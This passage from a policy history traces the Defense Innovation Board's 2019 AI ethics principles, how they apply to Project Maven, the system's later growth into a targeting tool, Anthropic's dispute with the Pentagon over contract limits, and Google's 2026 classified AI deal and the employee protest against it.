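The board planned a closed session for experts and a public hearing at each of three universities. It held the closed session at Harvard on 22 January 2019 but had to cancel the public hearing, because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legally required notice. Both sessions took place at Carnegie Mellon in March and at Stanford in April. About two dozen people spoke at the Stanford hearing, for up to five minutes each. The speakers included university professors, military contractors, veterans and the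 Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* (2019)).

The board accepted written comments until the end of September and received almost 200 pages. Some of the comments were friendly. *Comments for DIB meeting* (2019), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, called the board's role in developing principles "a critical next step". Participants in the closed sessions included Fei-Fei Li, by then back at Stanford; a product manager from Google; an adviser from the Red Cross; and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare. The board also interviewed Robert Work, Maven's founder. Heather Roff, who in June 2018 had challenged Work's argument about lives saved, became the project's outside expert and wrote the supporting document with members of the subcommittee.

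Officers and officials had a better chance to influence the text than the public did. The subcommittee began drafting only after the public hearings, but more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" a draft. The board said their comments helped it protect the ethical use of AI "without compromising mission effectiveness". It also tested the principles in a classified session and a tabletop exercise.

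The board approved the principles unanimously at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. Debate centered on the "off switch question", according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). The draft, printed in Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI*, said that AI systems should be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. Some members thought this left too much to chance, Klare reported, and the final text called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". An automatic shutdown would satisfy this wording, so it did not guarantee that a person could switch a system off. The board explained in a footnote that DoD already had weapons it could not recall after a certain point, and that a higher standard for AI could constrain the department.

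Mark Esper, by then secretary of defense, directed Deasy to adopt the board's principles, and Deasy announced the adoption on 24 February 2020, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). DoD changed some of the wording, so that people would now exercise appropriate "judgment and care". Its published version (Department of Defense, 2020) also dropped "human or automated", which the board had added in October, and "escalatory".

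### The principles applied to Maven

Only Google could grant the employees' two demands, to cancel Maven and to renounce warfare technology permanently. But DoD could have addressed some of the concerns behind them, for instance by promising not to use Maven's detections in signature strikes.

The board's "responsible" principle would require people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for the outcome. In the earlier example of the stopped pickup truck and the two people beside it, neither the analyst nor the commander could blame the detector. The board extended this responsibility to those who design, buy and test a system, and warned that the government's shielding of some suppliers from liability might encourage them to take more risks. The employees held a similar view, that a supplier shares responsibility for what its customer does, but they concluded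 that Google should refuse the work, while the board concluded that everyone involved should know their duties. The word "appropriate" comes from Directive 3000.09, and the right level depends on factors such as how close civilians are. The principle does not specify how long the analyst must watch the two people.

Under the "equitable" principle, DoD should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that could harm people. If Maven's training images contained few children, for example, the detector might miss a child beside a truck, and the principle would require the team to look for that flaw. Klare traces the principle partly to worries among the Google employees. The board avoided "fair" because DoD does not want its fights to be fair, and the board thought the principle might matter more for things like promotions than for combat. The principle does little about signature strikes,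 because a detector that finds men, women and children equally well would not stop an analyst from wrongly inferring that the men are fighters.

The employees had also feared that the military would use the software for things Google had not intended. The "traceable" principle partly addresses this fear by calling for methods and data sources that experts can audit, and the board suggested keeping records of who used a system and for what purpose. Such records could show, for example, that commanders were using a detector bought for counting trucks to choose targets. But the board meant the records for DoD, and a Google engineer would have had no right to see them.

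The "reliable" principle would probably have changed Maven's practice the most. Under it, a system should have an explicit domain of use, and DoD should test it there throughout its life. Maven's team had sent its first detector to terrain unlike that in its training video. The team should instead have defined where the detector was meant to work and tested each revision for use there. The board set no minimum accuracy, though it recommended that DoD develop benchmarks. Better accuracy would not satisfy an employee who opposed the strikes, since it would make the detector more useful for carrying them out.

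A "governable" system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it down. This matters a great deal for a weapon that attacks by itself, which the academics who supported the employees feared would come next, but less for Maven, because its users in Somalia had stopped using the software when it annoyed them.

None of the five principles bans a use of AI. They could rule out a detector that DoD had tested badly, but not one that worked well and was used to help kill the person it found. The Google employees objected to that use, and to military surveillance even when it went as planned. In a footnote, the board acknowledged that some members of the public had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, and referred readers to the law of war. Its members explained that the law of war, treaties and the Constitution already governed DoD's conduct, and that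 the principles addressed only the new questions AI raised. That division is reasonable for anyone who thinks those laws are enough, but the employees' letter asked Google to stay out of warfare technology whether or not its use was lawful.

### Early critics

Klare wrote in early 2019, in *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use*, that DoD hoped the principles would encourage AI experts to support military programs. When DoD adopted them, Suchman told a reporter that she worried they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. DoD was open about wanting to win back the industry, but that does not make the principles insincere. If engineers would return only if DoD accepted real limits, it had a reason to accept some, though vague wording could do little to reassure engineers who read the principles closely.

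Shanahan replied that the principles were deliberately broad, so that soldiers would not be bound by specific restrictions that could become outdated. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said. This is a good argument against writing a fixed accuracy score into policy, but a poor one against limiting what the military uses AI for, because a ban on using Maven in signature strikes would make as much sense if its detector improved. The board had openly written that it did not intend the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

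Critics also said the principles lacked force. Nextgov noted in October 2019 that the board's report was not binding. *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?* (2019) quoted Michael McQuade, who led the project for the board, as saying that adoption had to be the secretary's responsibility. The board had also recommended that a senior committee check that AI projects were consistent with the principles, and that the JAIC review how DoD carried them out. CNAS, in *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), welcomed the principles as a milestone but expected adopting and implementing them to be harder.

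Esper's decision made the principles official policy but did not settle how they would work in practice. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) complained that they contained little detail about the battlefield. DoD left the JAIC to coordinate their implementation, according to JAIC's *A Closer Look*.

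## What became of the project, the pledge and the principles, 2019 to 2026

Other companies had taken over Google's share of Maven by the time DoD adopted its five principles in February 2020. ECS Federal, the contractor that had hired Google, kept recruiting software firms. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) counted at least 21 that had taken part, including Amazon and Microsoft. Robert Work had feared in 2018 that other companies would follow Google out, but DoD found plenty of suppliers. The most important was Palantir, a data-integration company that Google's employees had named in their letter as the kind of firm they did not want to be associated with. Palantir built the user interface and workflow software, and rose from subcontractor to joint lead contractor with ECS.

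### From labeling video to ordering strikes

Maven's purpose changed too. Colonel Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with operations, and he found artillery officers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps who shared his interest. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the corps practiced finding targets and firing at them while the companies' engineers revised the software in 90-day cycles. According to Probasco, this work caused friction with the intelligence community, partly because it used money meant for intelligence analysis.

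The exercises produced the Maven Smart System, which both detects objects and helps operators strike them. The stopped pickup truck from the earlier example now appears in a yellow box on a map that combines drone video with satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and other sources, 179 of them at US Central Command in 2024. An operator who judges the truck to be a target selects it, and the software ranks the available weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Once the chain of command approves, the operator can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems to do this.

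A person still chooses the target and orders the attack, so the system remains decision support. But Google's 2018 phrase "for non-offensive uses only" does not fit it. Cukor had imagined a white dot that an operator could click to target a coordinate, and that has more or less become a product.

In May 2024, DoD gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, when the system had more than 20,000 users, DoD raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to about $1.3 billion. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. These figures may reflect accounts more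 than regular use, since Central Command had about 13,000 accounts in 2024 but only about 2,500 people logged in several times a week.

Still, there is little doubt that Maven is expanding. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that it become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data systems by September. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands the next month.

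### How many targets, and how much checking

Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that a senior targeting officer thought he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. That would cut the time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. Probasco found that in exercises, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 did that, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

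Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, again increased the number of targets the system could process. They can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest what to do about them. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before they were added and 5,000 with them.

The military has also used Maven in real attacks. Manson reported in 2024 that it had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February, and locate rocket launchers in Yemen. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is far below 5,000, so the larger figure is what the software can process, not how many places the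 military hits. Stanley called the results "magic on the battlefield", but in the remarks Harper reported, he did not say how many of the 13,000 targets Maven had found or how many were mistakes.

CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigor. Manson says that commanders still make the final call, but that the process is now so fast that they are becoming less able to verify what they see. CSIS drew partly on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, while Manson spoke to many of the system's users. Neither gives an error rate from combat. The academics who supported Google's employees in 2018 predicted that commanders would be tempted to weaken human review as they came to trust the software. Manson's account supports a milder version of that prediction, in which humans still do the review but have less time for it.

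### What remains of the five principles

The five principles apply to this system, at least formally. DoD reaffirmed them in a 2021 memo on responsible AI, and when it revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, it required AI in weapon systems to be consistent with them. Probasco lists the memo and the directive among DoD's main AI policies in 2024. Some of what her team learned about Maven fits the principles well. One company tested the software continuously. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse in changing weather and worked with the developers to improve it, and operators switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. These practices are much better than those of 2017, though any competent engineer might have recommended them without the principles.

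On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War. In its passage on "responsible AI" he rejected "utopian idealism" and called for models free of ideological tuning and of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI. The passage does not mention or repeal the five principles, so they probably remain official policy, but with much less support from the department's leadership.

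The new contract language also limits how far a worried supplier can rely on the principles. The Defense Innovation Board wrote them for the questions about AI that existing law left open, but under Hegseth's rule a company may not hold the Pentagon to anything beyond the law. The principles therefore matter only as far as the Pentagon chooses to apply them to itself. The board can no longer remind it to do so, because Hegseth merged it with another advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, in early 2026 to form a Science, Technology and Innovation Board.

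### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

Anthropic, one of Maven's own suppliers, was the first company to fight the new language. It had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, and its language model, Claude, powered Maven's language features. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons but did not prohibit helping people find targets, so the company was asking for far less than Google's employees had in 2018. The military reportedly used Claude through Maven in the Iran war.

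During a renegotiation, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions and accept "any lawful use". In late February 2026 it threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions, and Hegseth applied the label, which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

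Anthropic sued, and two courts have ruled differently. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling is hard on any supplier that wants enforceable limits, because it would need some power over the product to enforce them. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

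### Google drops the pledge and signs

On 4 February 2025, a year before this dispute, Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, head of the company's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced the change with his colleague James Manyika. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and that democracies should lead and work with companies that shared their values.

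This is a reason for working with the military, which the 2018 principles had already allowed in many areas. It justifies dropping the weapons clause only if democracies need Google's help with weapons in particular. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, answered that even then Google could supply AI for some uses and refuse others. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he also disputes Hassabis's assurance to staff that the principles had not changed. Only a test of whether benefits substantially outweigh harms remained. Turner objects that this is a promise to decide case by case, which a company cannot break.

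In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). The news site The Information had obtained some of the terms. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, could not verify them but quoted two. In one, Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, unless humans exercise "appropriate" oversight and control. Under the other, Google gets no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful decisions about its operations.

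As reported, the wording on surveillance and weapons does not bind the Pentagon. "Should not" expresses an expectation, and the second clause removes any power to insist on it. Even if the wording were binding, the condition about human oversight can be read as covering surveillance as well as weapons, which would allow supervised mass surveillance. "Appropriate" is undefined, as it was in DoD's Directive 3000.09 and its principles. Maven's targeting process, in which a person approves each target, would satisfy the oversight condition.

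Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said this obliges Google to remove safeguards that block a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon gave some guarantee against domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, though OpenAI had published only part of it. Google's 2018 principles distinguished general-purpose tools from custom solutions, and a general model whose filters Google changes for a military customer is somewhere between the two.

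It is unclear whether the agreement brought Google back to Maven. CSIS could not tell which companies' models would replace Claude in Maven, and Palantir has since named xAI and OpenAI among the suppliers. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run on board something like a drone, and worried more about the precedent for later systems.

### The second protest

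More than 560 Google employees published a letter to Sundar Pichai on 27 April, hours before the first report of the deal. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* describes the letter as a request to refuse this kind of deal. The number of signers soon passed 600, including directors and vice presidents, and reached about 1,000 within a week. According to Gizmodo, the signers feared "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but wrote that their concern "extends beyond" these.

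A Google spokesman replied that the company remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In a memo to staff, Google wrote that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. The DeepMind researcher complained that Google had not acknowledged the agreement in the memo, and that many colleagues still did not know about it.

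Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body, which Hassabis passed to policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. He also organized a petition, signed by about 250 colleagues, to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner resigned because Google had signed without binding restrictions on such weapons or on mass surveillance. He argued that a supplier to a classified network may never learn what its customer does. He wrote that even Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Dean left Google in August, though Turner notes that no public information connects his departure with the deal.

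Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned as well, as did a Google director who accused management of having lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, stopped working the day after the April announcement, used up her sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she also objected to Google's contract with the Israeli government and did not want to help build technology that makes it easier to escalate a war. She had come to doubt that general-purpose AI would benefit society at all.

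### Why Google did not back down again

The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures than the one in 2018. Its 1,000 signers were roughly half a percent of the more than 180,000 people now employed by Google's parent company, while the 2018 signers were about 7 percent of Google's staff. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position, and that Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal discussion and had closed many mailing lists and the internal social network. This probably kept the protest small. But employees could still organize. Turner criticized the Pentagon's demands in a large DeepMind channel and collected his 250 signatures in a day or two.

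Microsoft and Amazon were already working for the military in 2018, and Google still gave up the Maven contract. That weakens another argument Google could make, that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

The threat of retaliation was new. DoD had only complained when Google left Maven, but by 2026 Google's managers had just watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from its customers. The New York Times reported in March that some officials already distrusted Google because of what happened in 2018 and feared it would back out again. This helps explain why Google accepted "any lawful" use, but not why it had dropped the weapons pledge a year earlier or why it apparently got weaker terms than OpenAI, which was also dealing with the Pentagon.

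OpenAI's case also shows that pressure could still work. After its deal led to a customer boycott and a senior resignation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's deal attracted less attention outside the company, though Fortune (2026) counted the public fight with staff among the troubles of a difficult year at DeepMind, and Turner notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Google still kept the agreement.

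The best explanation is that Google's leaders had already decided they wanted this work, and a smaller protest with less public support gave them little reason to reconsider. The employees' demand was also harder to meet than in 2018, when Google could satisfy many of them by letting a contract run out. They now needed Pichai to turn down or withdraw from a new agreement while the Pentagon was punishing a competitor for refusing the same terms.
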